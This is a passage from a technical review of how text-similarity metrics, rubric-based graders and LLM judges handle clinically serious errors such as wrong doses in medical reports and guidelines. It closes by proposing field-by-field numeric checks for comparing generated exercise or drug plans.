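In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) avoided the length problem by applying every kind of edit to the same collection of spine MRI reports. They made the edits with fixed rules instead of an LLM. One rule replaced words with synonyms, such as "slight" for "mild". Another reversed findings by removing negations, so that "no evidence of" became "evidence of". A third moved findings to a different part of the spine, for example from the disc between the L4 and L5 vertebrae to the one below it.

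On the rescaled metric, a report compared with itself scores 100, and a string of random words of the same length scores 0. This accounts for BERTScore's narrow range, because each point is now 1% of the distance between identical and meaningless text.

| Edit | Drop in BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | 6.6% |
| Reversed findings | 6.6% |
| Wrong location in the spine | 5.3% |
| Exchanged medical terms | 5.5% |
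| Superficial changes to structure | 11.5% |

Reversing the findings lowered the similarity score no more than using synonyms did, and putting them at the wrong vertebra lowered it less. The largest drop came from changes such as opening with a chatbot's "Certainly, here is the report" or printing the whole report twice.

The rules changed varying numbers of words, so the table doesn't compare edits of equal size. A long list of synonyms can change many words in one report, while the reversal rule has nothing to remove in a report without negations, such as the paper's sample report. If many reports had no negations, the average drop for reversed findings would be smaller than the drop in the reports that changed.

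Palau and colleagues are also inconsistent about what counts as an error. They exchanged "disc bulge" for "disc herniation", and they describe this as a change of diagnosis in the main text but as a harmless synonym in the supplement. They also added stock phrases to test superficial changes, but one of these is a clinical claim that the scan shows no additional significant abnormalities.

None of the edits changed a measurement, so the test can't show how BERTScore responds to a different size or dose. Changing "L4-L5" to "L5-S1" replaces digits, but those digits identify a location in the spine.

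The same study also found errors in real model output. The researchers asked several models to report on scans of the lower back. MAIRA-2, which Microsoft researchers developed for chest X-rays, began its sample report by describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size, although the scan was not of either organ. Yet MAIRA-2's reports had an average BERTScore of 89.7 against the radiologists' reports, close to the best model's 91.6. The best models were also unreliable. When Palau and colleagues asked which discs were abnormal, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on abnormal and normal discs) was 50–57%, where guessing gives 50%.

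*CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to plant one, two or "multiple" errors in chest CT reports, then compared each altered report with the original. With multiple errors, BERTScore fell by about 0.02, less than any of the other seven metrics. GREEN fell by 0.08 with one error, 0.13 with two and 0.61 with multiple.

Part of this difference comes from scale. BERTScore's developers offer a rescaling that, with a baseline of 0.85, would turn a drop of 0.02 into 0.13, which is still much smaller than GREEN's drop. A small drop would not matter if harmless changes lowered the score even less, but the study doesn't allow that comparison. Sharma and colleagues tested rephrasing on AI-written reports, which they scored against radiologists' reports, but planted the errors in the radiologists' reports themselves.

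The planted errors mostly swapped left and right or reversed a negation, so this was not a test of numerical errors either. Nobody checked whether the LLM had made the edits as instructed, so the number of errors in the reports is somewhat uncertain.

Clinical experts also rated 175 AI-written reports on which the metrics had disagreed most. GREEN's rank correlation with their ratings was 0.70, while BERTScore and three older text-similarity metrics had correlations between 0.26 and 0.35. Choosing reports this way makes differences between metrics easy to see, but the correlations could be quite different for ordinary reports.

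### Embeddings of whole documents

The evidence on whole-text embeddings, which Lee used, is more favourable. *Clinical Note Comparison and Data Retrieval Via Embedding Vectors* (2026) tested eight embedding models on synthetic hospital discharge summaries in English, Finnish and Swedish. The researchers deleted, modified or paraphrased content, each at three levels of severity, and measured how far the embedding moved.

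On average, deleting or modifying content moved the embedding further than paraphrasing did, as an evaluator would want, but individual cases varied a good deal. Paraphrasing moved the embedding further in 13.8% of cases for multilingual-E5-large and in none for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

This is evidence that embeddings can tell a changed fact from changed wording. It is weaker evidence about doses, because the abstract reports results for modified content in general and does not separate out changes to numbers. Qwen3-Embedding-8B also did barely better than chance on Deng and colleagues' whole-number questions. Those questions were a harder test, but one embedding model can evidently do well with changed content and badly with numbers.

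Training can improve how a model handles measurements. *QureRadEmbed* describes a radiology model that researchers at the company Qure.ai built by training Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a smaller relative of the same model. Before training, they gave the model sets of three descriptions and checked whether the two with the closest sizes had the most similar embeddings. They did 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's accuracy at telling left from right was higher, at 66.1%.

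The researchers then trained it on millions of examples with explicit rules for how much each difference should matter. For two sizes a and b, one of the rules sets the target

similarity = 1 − 2|a − b| / max(a, b)

The target similarity is −0.33 for masses of 3 cm and 9 cm, and 0.8 for distances of 1 cm and 0.9 cm. After training, the model ordered 99.6% of test descriptions correctly on average across ten attributes, including size, number, side and severity. So training can improve embeddings' poor handling of sizes.

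However, the rule measures relative difference and does not account for clinical limits. Applied to the heart-rate targets from the first section, it would give 0.67 for 50% and 60% of maximum, and 0.88 for 62% and 66%. But under Lee's bands, only the second pair spans two intensity levels. A model trained this way would need a separate rule to treat 64% as a boundary.

The gains were also uneven. The last stage of training taught the model to track two attributes at once, such as a nodule's size and the side it was on. After that stage, accuracy on the original size test fell from 99.8% to 70.7%, while it stayed at 99.9% on a newer one. The correlation between the model's similarity scores and people's ratings of sentence pairs also fell, from 0.428 before training to 0.246 after it.

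### Left and right in a full report

The 99.6% comes from short synthetic descriptions. To test whole reports, the Qure.ai researchers took real reports and changed one sentence in each, for example by altering a side, size or severity, or by adding or removing a finding. They also had an LLM paraphrase the original without changing its meaning. They then counted how often the report with the error scored lower than the paraphrase, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

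| Comparison with paraphrases | X-ray, all errors | X-ray, wrong side | CT, all errors | CT, wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding per report | 53.7% | 9.7% | 54.1% | 7.4% |
| Sentence by sentence | 61.8% | 45.2% | 71.7% | 63.0% |
| GREEN | 74.3% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 77.8% |

With one embedding per report, the trained model scored a report that named the wrong side of the body above a correct paraphrase more than 90% of the time. Yet it ordered over 98% of short descriptions correctly by side. The error is most likely diluted in a full report, because swapping "left" for "right" changes one word while a paraphrase changes dozens. Matching the reports sentence by sentence with the same model helped a great deal, which supports this explanation.

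Results also depend on the choice of harmless text. In another collection of X-ray reports, the harmless versions replaced a few words with synonyms instead of paraphrasing the whole report, and the trained model gave the serious error the lower score 90.7% of the time. Repeated LLM outputs usually differ in wording throughout, so comparing them is closer to the harder case of full paraphrase.

The planted errors included changed sizes, but the overall figures combine them with the other kinds of error, so the results for size errors alone may be better or worse than those for side errors. Of the planted-error tests described so far, only this one and the one by Li and colleagues deliberately altered measurements.

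GREEN was the most accurate of the three methods but also by far the slowest. On the same hardware, it took 2,755 seconds to compare 1,000 pairs of reports, while the embedding model took 8.8 seconds. This may not matter much for a study of repeated outputs, because GREEN would take about nine minutes to compare the 190 pairs from 20 outputs. However, GREEN is designed for radiology reports and could not simply be applied to exercise programmes or drug doses.

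### Speech-recognition errors

Planting errors is convenient, but researchers have to choose which ones to plant. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz et al., 2025) used real errors that speech-recognition software had made in 42 conversations between patients and a doctor or an automated clinical agent. Two clinicians compared 298 of the patients' statements with the software's transcripts and judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, marking the impact as none, minimal or significant. They agreed on 79% of the statements and settled the rest by discussion.

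Ellis and colleagues then checked 28 metrics against these labels, including SBERT similarity computed with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the same model Lee used. They also tested entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another. They ran these models in both directions, so that a high score meant each version implied the other.

| Metric | Average drop from no impact to significant impact | Rank correlation with impact |
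|---|---|---|
| Entailment models (three sizes) | 0.46–0.51 | 0.39–0.42 |
| SBERT similarity | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Word error rate | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, counts wrong, missing and extra words. The table gives the size of each effect without its sign. The rank correlations compare the metrics more fairly, because an entailment score can range from near 0 to near 1 while BERTScore stays in a narrow band.

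SBERT similarity tended to fall as errors mattered more to clinicians, and it matched their judgement better than BERTScore or a count of wrong words did. This is the best evidence here that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 similarity reflects clinical importance to some extent. Ellis and colleagues still consider the link too weak to rely on, and with a correlation of 0.32, many dangerous errors still score high.

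The statements were also unusually easy cases for an embedding model. They averaged 11 words, so a single wrong word had a large effect, and the average word error rate was 52%, or about one error for every two words. Transcripts with that many errors will often lose something important as well. One changed percentage in a 12-week exercise programme is much harder to detect.

Two transcription errors from the study show how the scores can go wrong even in short texts. A patient with shallow breathing and a possible allergic reaction was asked about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "Not throat", but the software transcribed this as "not so". The clinicians rated the error as significant because a closing throat is an emergency and the transcript no longer rules it out. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which the software transcribed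 as "it's sitting fine actually". The clinicians saw no change in meaning.

SBERT similarity was 0.74 for the dangerous error and 0.50 for the harmless one, and BERTScore was 0.97 and 0.89, respectively. All 28 metrics, including the entailment models, wrongly ranked the dangerous error above the harmless one. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their point, so the examples don't show how common such reversals are. Neither error involves a number, and the study did not report numeric errors separately.

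### Rewritten drug guidelines

A different kind of real error appears when an LLM rewrites a correct text. Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, had GPT-4 simplify 20 guidelines from the Injectable Medicines Guide, which British nurses use to prepare and give injections. The prompt told GPT-4 to keep the semantic similarity to the original above 0.9. GPT-4 could not calculate this, but the researchers hoped the instruction would keep the output close to the source.

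They calculated BERTScore themselves afterwards, and it ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, with an average of 0.92. They cite an earlier finding that two professional translations of the same sentences averaged 0.815. By that standard, the rewritten guidelines were very close to the originals.

Three intensive care pharmacists then compared the two versions section by section for clinically relevant differences. At least one of them found an omission in 30 of the 153 sections (20%), a change of meaning in 18 (12%) and an addition in 7 (5%). One rewrite changed "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure). Another changed "mg/mL" to "mg", which replaces a concentration with an amount. Five millilitres of a 10 mg/mL solution contain 50 mg, so a nurse who read "10 mg" could misjudge the dose fivefold. Elsewhere, GPT-4 left out one of several doses or an entire section.

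The pharmacists often disagreed. In 36 of the 55 cases, only one of the three noticed the problem, and all three agreed on just eight, all of them omissions. Some of the changes were matters of interpretation, such as wording that made a side effect sound probable instead of possible. The researchers caused some of the omissions by mistakenly telling GPT-4 to remove the sizes of infusion bags, which accounts for 6 of the 12 comments about omissions from the dilution sections. These omissions still count against BERTScore, because the text is missing a number regardless of who caused the error.

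BERTScore was not a good guide to which guidelines had the most problems. The pharmacists' findings clustered in the guidelines for amiodarone (0.95), amoxicillin (0.91), furosemide (0.88) and propofol (0.91). Amiodarone, a powerful heart drug, had one of the highest scores in the set. The pharmacists found nothing wrong with the guidelines for levetiracetam (0.92) or paracetamol (0.94). A cut-off of 0.9 would have flagged furosemide, phenytoin and vancomycin, but missed amiodarone, amoxicillin and propofol.

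Jones and colleagues conclude that nobody should use current LLMs to edit guidelines without carefully checking the result. They still see some use for a similarity cut-off, provided that software scores each rewrite and rejects any that fall below it. The amiodarone result suggests that such a cut-off would catch heavy rewriting more reliably than a single altered unit.

### Equivalent texts with low scores

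Similarity scores can also be low for texts that mean the same thing. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gave "renal cell carcinoma" and "RCC" a score of 0.06. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* used cosine similarity to grade LLM extractions from medical reports, including free-text entries such as the type of disease. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the grader, an LLM that correctly wrote "RCC" where the reference had the full name would have got almost no credit.

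An isolated abbreviation is an extreme case because no other words raise the score. In a full report, both versions would mention the kidney, the scan and the treatment, so the similarity would be much higher. But this shared text would also raise the score if the two versions named different cancers.

Harmless rewording also lowers scores in less extreme cases. In the X-ray pairs from Li and colleagues, BERTScore averaged 0.8891 for harmless changes to negative findings, such as "no pleural effusion is seen" becoming "there is no definite pleural effusion". The shortened context explains some of this, as it does for sizes. Even so, a cut-off of 0.95, set to catch changed measurements, would reject many of these pairs and still pass a serious size error with the average score of 0.99.

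Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve the problem either. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the two names for kidney cancer score 0.06, the harmless change from "feeling" to "sitting" scores 0.50, and the transcript that lost the patient's answer about a closing throat scores 0.74. Any cut-off low enough to accept the two harmless pairs also accepts the dangerous one.

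## Rubrics and LLM judges given wrong doses

A language model that reads an answer might recognise a dangerous dose that an embedding would mostly average out. GREEN, one such judge, beat embeddings on full radiology reports, and Lee used an LLM judge to label exercise intensity. In medical benchmarks, the judge usually scores an answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. HealthBench, for example, has about 5,000 health conversations. Physicians chose the criteria for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

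In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores fall when an answer contains a serious mistake. Their opening example compares a safe instruction with a copy in which the dose is a hundred times too high. The same grader, using the same rubric, gave the two answers indistinguishable scores.

### One error per answer

In the main experiment, OpenAI's o3 answered the benchmark questions, and a second model inserted a single error into a copy of each answer. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong diagnoses, invented evidence and under-triage (telling someone who needs urgent care to wait). Two types involve numbers. A dosage error changes the dose, frequency or duration of the right treatment. A threshold error changes the cut-off or target that governs the right action.

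Each numeric edit removed at most six tokens and added at most six. One example in the instructions lowers the dose of prednisolone, a steroid, from 40 mg to 5 mg a day during an asthma flare. If the answer gave the same value twice, the model had to change both.

Another LLM then rejected edits that would not affect care. Its instructions include an example of a rejected edit, which changes a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85 for a patient whose urgent problem is high potassium.

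Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and a clinical pharmacist, checked a sample of 117 pairs from HealthBench, with two reviewers for each pair. With the change highlighted, they judged whether it could alter the patient's diagnosis or management. They said yes in 80.3% of the reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. They said yes in all 18 reviews of dosage errors and all 18 reviews of threshold errors, though each type had only nine pairs and "could" is a low bar.

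The model that planted the errors had no access to the rubrics. *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) had a different purpose, which was to build a system that writes a rubric for each case. According to Farrow and colleagues, that paper tested its rubrics with errors that an LLM had designed to contradict them. Such a test can show that a grader applies a relevant criterion correctly, but real mistakes may fall outside every criterion.

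### Paired AUROC

Farrow and colleagues scored the original and the altered answer separately and summarised the results with the paired AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For N pairs, it is

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / N

A win means the original answer scored higher than the altered one, and a tie means the scores were equal. If the original wins three of ten pairs, loses one and ties six, the AUROC is (3 + 6/2)/10 = 0.6. A perfect rubric would have an AUROC of 1.

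A rubric gets an AUROC of 0.5 if the error never changes its score, giving ten ties, or if the error changes its score at random, with five wins and five losses. The share of ties is therefore needed to distinguish the two cases.

| Benchmark and error | Original higher | Tied | Altered higher | Paired AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, all types | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 (0.571–0.628) |
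| HealthBench, dosage | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 0.541 (0.497–0.586) |
| HealthBench, threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 0.518 (0.485–0.553) |
| LiveMedBench, all types | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 (0.523–0.565) |
| LiveMedBench, dosage | 8.9% | 84.6% | 6.5% | 0.512 (0.488–0.536) |
| LiveMedBench, threshold | 11.5% | 80.3% | 8.2% | 0.517 (0.492–0.542) |
| HealthBench Professional, all types | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 (0.501–0.531) |
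| HealthBench Professional, dosage | 3.6% | 92.7% | 3.6% | 0.500 (0.482–0.518) |
| HealthBench Professional, threshold | 5.8% | 90.9% | 3.4% | 0.512 (0.493–0.534) |

LiveMedBench uses real cases from online consultations, and HealthBench Professional uses tasks from clinicians' own work. On all three benchmarks, a tie in rubric scores was the most common outcome, and neither kind of numeric error was distinguishable from chance. An evaluator who treated equal rubric scores as a sign of equivalent answers would have accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong doses on HealthBench and over 90% on HealthBench Professional.

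In 11.6% of the HealthBench dosage pairs, the answer with the wrong dose scored higher. Much of this is probably noise, because when the researchers regraded the same answers on another day, 13% of pairs changed between win, tie and loss. Such noise should produce about as many false wins as false losses, so the 19.9% of wins also overstates how often the grader noticed the dose.

The dosage result depends somewhat on the models involved. Farrow and colleagues also tested HealthBench with two other models planting the errors, two other graders, and two other models writing the answers. Across these six variations, the AUROC for dosage errors ranged from 0.555 to 0.670 and was always significantly above chance. Replacing GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025) with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader raised it from 0.555 to 0.630. The AUROC for threshold errors stayed between 0.500 and 0.549 throughout.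 Rubrics can therefore detect wrong doses to some extent, but even the highest AUROC is closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect detection (1.0).

Rubric graders detect some kinds of damage. On HealthBench, their AUROC for under-triage was 0.846. *RubricRobustness*, which deliberately damaged answers that graders had already scored, reports that the graders reliably caught statements with reversed meanings but often failed to penalise irrelevant filler.

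### Criteria that name the number

A rubric can catch a wrong dose only if at least one of its criteria checks the dose. Suppose the rubric for the asthma question gives credit for recommending oral steroids, advising the patient to keep using the preventer inhaler, and listing signs of an emergency. The answer with 5 mg of prednisolone meets all three criteria, and so does the one with 40 mg. Only a criterion that requires 40 mg a day would directly separate them.

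Some criteria mention a dose without stating it. An example in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) requires a "specific correct initial dose" of a second blood pressure drug that agrees with guidelines. The grader must already know the guideline dose to apply this criterion.

Farrow and colleagues had three LLMs label whether each question-specific criterion in HealthBench concerned the content that the error had changed. There was no relevant criterion for 24% of the altered answers with under-triage errors, 72% of those with dosage errors, and 88% of those with threshold errors. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that chest pain calls for urgent care, but is less likely to list every dose and cut-off that an answer might mention.

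These gaps limit what any grader can achieve. A grader that caught every numeric error that had a relevant criterion, and scored the remaining pairs as ties, would have an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.28/2 = 0.64 for dosage and 0.5 + 0.12/2 = 0.56 for thresholds. A grader could exceed these figures only by catching other errors through a general criterion, such as one requiring accurate information.

General criteria did little to detect the errors. The AUROC of individual criteria averaged 0.54 for those shared between many questions and 0.61 for question-specific ones that the LLMs had labelled as relevant to the error. Only 1,170 of the 14,374 question-specific criteria had that label. The rest averaged 0.508, about the same as chance, so question-specific criteria did not help when they were about something else.

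Relevant criteria had an AUROC of 0.616 for dosage errors and 0.638 for threshold errors, compared with 0.511 and 0.501 for general criteria. Even the relevant criteria missed many errors, perhaps because any criterion that referred to the affected drug was labelled relevant. For example, a criterion that rewards recommending ibuprofen would count as relevant, although an answer with any dose would meet it.

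Adding more criteria is not enough either. On HealthBench and LiveMedBench, questions with longer rubrics had fewer ties, but AUROC did not rise with the number of criteria because the extra criteria produced more losses as well as more wins.

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues tested graders on 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a set of questions based on research papers. With 12 general criteria, such as medical accuracy and completeness, the AUROC was 0.583 for a small grader, Qwen3-14B, and 0.794 for GPT-4.1. With about 29 detailed criteria per question, which included the right facts, it rose to 0.785 for Qwen3-14B and 0.826 for GPT-4.1. The detailed rubric closed most of the gap between the models by supplying facts the smaller one did not know.

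Without the criteria that checked specific facts, GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. However, the system that wrote the detailed rubrics had access to the abstract each correct answer came from, and rubric writers rarely have a source that closely matches the answer being graded.

### A criterion for wrong doses

One remedy is to warn the grader about numeric errors in general. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 error types into a criterion. One criterion described an answer with the correct treatment but the wrong dosage, frequency, timing or schedule. The grader applied it to 30.8% of the answers with a planted dosage error and 1.4% of the matching originals. For threshold errors, the figures were 16.7% and 1.8%.

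This does better than the original rubrics and flags few of the original answers, but it still misses more than two-thirds of the wrong doses. The criterion specifies the kind of mistake to look for but not the correct value, which the grader has to recall.

The grader's memory is an unreliable reference for whether a study exists. The criterion for invented evidence caught 90.6% of the fabricated studies. But when the researchers replaced 30 fabricated studies with real ones published after 2024, the grader called 29 of the answers fabricated, often because of the date.

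A low rate of flags on original answers could also mean either that the answers are right or that the grader shares the mistakes of the model that wrote them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge may overlook errors that GPT models generally fail to recognise. Here, one OpenAI model, o3, wrote the answers and another, GPT-4.1, graded them. The shared developer does not affect the planted errors, which came from Google's Gemini, but it could hide errors in the original answers.

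### Checking claims against search results

A judge can look the number up instead of relying on memory. Farrow and colleagues built a simple system in which GPT-4.1 split an answer into separate claims, about 32 on average, turned each claim into web searches, and checked whether the results supported it. They ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, excluding errors that only removed text.

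The system isolated the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and marked 87.5% of those claims as unsupported. It therefore flagged the error in about 78% of all pairs, a large improvement on a rubric that had detected none. But it also marked the corresponding claim in the original answers as unsupported in 55.3% of cases.

| Planted error | Pairs | Altered claim flagged | Original claim flagged |
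|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 types | 380 | 78% | 55% |
| Dosage | 36 | 83% | 56% |
| Threshold | 36 | 61% | 53% |

Claims that the system failed to isolate count as missed in the middle column, so both percentages use all the pairs. Counted this way, the system separated wrong doses from the originals fairly well but barely separated wrong thresholds from them. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 36 pairs of each type.

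The flags on original answers are hard to interpret because nobody had verified those answers. Some of the flagged claims may be mistakes by o3. Others may be correct claims that the search failed to confirm. Under the prompt, the judge must answer "not supported" whenever the evidence doesn't address a claim, even if it would otherwise rate the claim true, so a correct dose missing from the search results gets the same verdict as a wrong one. Clinicians would have to check the flagged originals to learn how many flags were false alarms.

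### Judges that can see the record

LLM judges are much better at checking some medical numbers when they have the patient's data. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested them on AI agents that look up laboratory results and propose orders in a simulated health record. Ghafouri turned 193 correct runs into 416 copies with one error each and had six open-weight LLMs judge them. Some copies had a potassium or magnesium dose that was ten times too high or too low. Others kept the number but changed the unit, for example from milliequivalents to milligrams.

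| Error | Copies | Average detection by the six judges | Detection by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold dose error | 18 | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 49% | 35% |

These judges had access to the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data returned from the record, and they flagged only 6% of the correct runs. Given only the task and the agent's final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones and flagged more than half of the correct runs.

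Ghafouri measures performance as the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their correct originals flagged. Halving this difference and adding 0.5 gives the paired AUROC for a yes-or-no verdict. Across all eight error types, the difference was 0.75, or an AUROC of 0.875. The best whole-benchmark AUROC in Farrow and colleagues' main experiment was 0.599.

The two studies are compatible. Ghafouri asked for a verdict on a short task and supplied the evidence needed to reach it, while the HealthBench graders had to grade a long answer against criteria that mostly concerned other things. The dose errors in the health record were also all tenfold. A judge that catches those could still miss a heart-rate target raised from 50% to 70%, which is only 1.4 times the original.

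Even with the correct number available, the judges missed about half of the values that contradicted the record. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations for "safe" verdicts, and nine acknowledged the contradiction. This fits the conclusion in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that LLM judges do not reliably apply rubrics as formal rules. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching these misreported values.

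Medical training did not help either. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general version and the other four judges caught all nine. Nine cases are too few to estimate how often MedGemma would fail, but they show that a medical model isn't automatically the safer judge.

A judge with a low false-alarm rate can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did.

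Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, also gave judges the source material, here a consultation transcript, along with a clinical note. They tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that differed by one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact. The 79–94% range covers all kinds of additions and alterations, so it may not hold for wrong doses alone.

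A missing dose or load can change a patient's care as much as a wrong one. Detection of omissions improved when Fox and colleagues had the judge list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. A more conservative version flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Lee's judge had an easier task with missing lifting intensities because its instructions listed that item by name.

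## Pairing similarity with field-by-field numeric checks

Rubric graders often miss a wrong dose. A more direct approach is to take the numbers out of the two texts and compare them as numbers, leaving the similarity score to cover the rest. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before looking at any outputs, list the fields that could change the patient's care, such as dose, interval, exercise intensity and session length.
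2. For each field, extract a value, a unit and a time period from each output, and keep the words they came from.
3. Convert everything to common units.
4. Compare the two values using a tolerance chosen for that field, and compare each value with a clinical limit.
5. If an output gives no value for a field, report it as missing instead of skipping the field.

The record needs a separate field for the time period of a dose. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of methotrexate, which some patients take once a week. If someone copies "20 mg once weekly" as "20 mg once daily", the value and unit stay the same, but the weekly total rises from 20 mg to 140 mg, which can kill the patient.

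Keeping the original words lets a reviewer check the extraction without rereading the whole output. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) proposes a fuller record for medical research that also includes the population, uncertainty, source and whether a person has reviewed the entry. The design's accuracy still needs broader testing.

### Two walking plans

Suppose a model writes two plans for the 68-year-old woman. Plan A reads "Walk for 30 minutes on five days a week, at 50% of your maximum heart rate." Plan B reads "Take a half-hour walk five times a week, at 70% of your maximum heart rate." After converting "half-hour" to 30 minutes, a program could produce these records, using tolerances invented for the example:

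| Field | Plan A | Plan B | Largest difference allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 5 sessions per week | 5 sessions per week | 1 session | Match |
| Intensity | 50% HRmax | 70% HRmax | 10 percentage points | Mismatch |
| Time | 30 minutes per session | 30 minutes per session | 5 minutes | Match |
| Type | Walking | Walking | None | Match |

The comparison shows that the plans differ, but determining which one is wrong requires a limit from outside the two texts. If her clinician wants low-intensity exercise for the first month, which means below 64% in Lee's bands, only Plan A meets the limit. If both plans had said 70%, every field would have matched even though both plans exceeded the limit.

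### Averages and pass rules

Now suppose the two plans have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The evaluator could turn the field results into a score as well, which would be 3/4 = 0.75, and average the two:

(0.98 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.865

With a cut-off of 0.85, the pair passes. Checking more fields makes this worse, because the one mismatch then counts for less. If 11 of 12 fields matched, the average would be about 0.95. The heart-rate target would again carry little weight, even though the evaluator had extracted it from the text.

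A stricter rule accepts a pair only if every critical field passes. If a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, this is the same as taking the lowest score among those fields instead of the average. Here the lowest is 0, so the rule rejects the pair, however high its cosine similarity. Not every field has to be critical. Swapping walking for cycling might make no difference to a healthy adult but matter a good deal to someone with a bad knee.

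Machine translation researchers have tried several ways of combining scores. In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) started with COMET, the neural metric that reacted only weakly to changed numbers. In one version, they took a weighted average of COMET, BLEU and chrF, an older metric that counts shared characters. In another, they aligned each translation with the reference, marked every piece of a word as matching or not, and gave COMET these marks as extra input during training.

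| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Planted errors ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| COMET alone | 0.321 | 93.7% |
| Weighted average | 0.317 | 95.1% |
| COMET with word-level marks | 0.334 | 96.2% |

The last column is the share of cases in which the metric scored a translation above a copy with one planted mistake. Averaging caught more mistakes but agreed slightly less with people. Marking where the texts differed improved both figures, which suggests that keeping local differences separate for as long as possible helps. On the most serious mistakes, though, the weighted average did slightly better than the marks, at 96.9% against 96.5%. Few of the 35 kinds of planted mistakes involved numbers, and none of these metrics used a rule that a single wrong number could trigger.

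### Missing values

If neither output gives an intensity, a program that doesn't handle missing values will treat the two blanks as a match. But the patient still has no intensity to follow, and two trainers could choose different ones. The program should therefore report "missing in both" and "missing in one" as separate results, and neither should count as a pass for a critical field.

Chatbots often leave these values out. Zaleski also checked how complete ChatGPT's exercise advice was for the 26 populations. ChatGPT gave full information about frequency for two populations, intensity for two and time for one. Most of the gaps were in advice on resistance and flexibility exercise. Lee's three-model study found the same kind of gap in Gemini's lifting intensities.

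Filling missing fields with typical values would defeat the purpose of a numeric check. In *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*, Fei, Turali and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to work out how many days of medication patients with opioid addiction had received. In one clinic, about 20% of the records lacked key entries, so they filled in the usual daily quantity for that drug and the median total. This is reasonable for estimating coverage across hundreds of patients, but in a consistency check it would put the same number into both records and turn an omission into a match.

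### Quantities that are hard to compare

Many prescriptions give a range instead of a single number. Comparing the lower ends with each other and the upper ends with each other is safer than checking for overlap or comparing midpoints. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, 50–60% and 55–65% of maximum heart rate match because they differ by five points at both ends, while 40–80% and 58–62% don't match because they differ by 18. An overlap check would accept the second pair, and would match 40–80% with almost any other range. A midpoint check would also accept the pair, since both ranges have a midpoint of 60%.

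The record also needs fields for both ends of a range. *Automatic Posology Structuration* (Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues, 2025) introduces a format for French dosing instructions that has a minimum and a maximum for how often and how long to take a drug, but only one value for the amount taken each time, so it would keep only one of the numbers in "one or two tablets".

Vague wording is harder still, because a phrase like "every few weeks" has no exact rate. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) tested ways of recording how often patients with epilepsy have seizures. One format has the model convert every frequency to seizures per month, so two a week becomes about 8.7. Another uses broad categories, which are easier to assign but cannot express a range or the length of a seizure-free period.

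The evaluator faces the same choice when one plan gives exercise intensity as a heart rate and the other as a rating of perceived exertion (RPE). No formula turns an RPE of 12 into an exact percentage of maximum heart rate for a particular patient. The evaluator can convert both to intensity bands, and by Lee's cut-offs an RPE of 12 and a target of 65% of maximum heart rate are both moderate. But two plans in the same band can still differ, and the conversion is unreliable for patients whose medication slows the heart. For them, "not comparable" may be the correct result. It is better to ask for both measures in the prompt.

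A program should store each drug's amount per dose, interval and daily total separately. Two regimens can have the same daily total but different intervals, which is why Hambrick and colleagues used a middle grade for antibiotics. For some other drugs, how the daily total is divided hardly matters. The evaluator has to decide which of the three fields are critical for each drug, because that can't be calculated.

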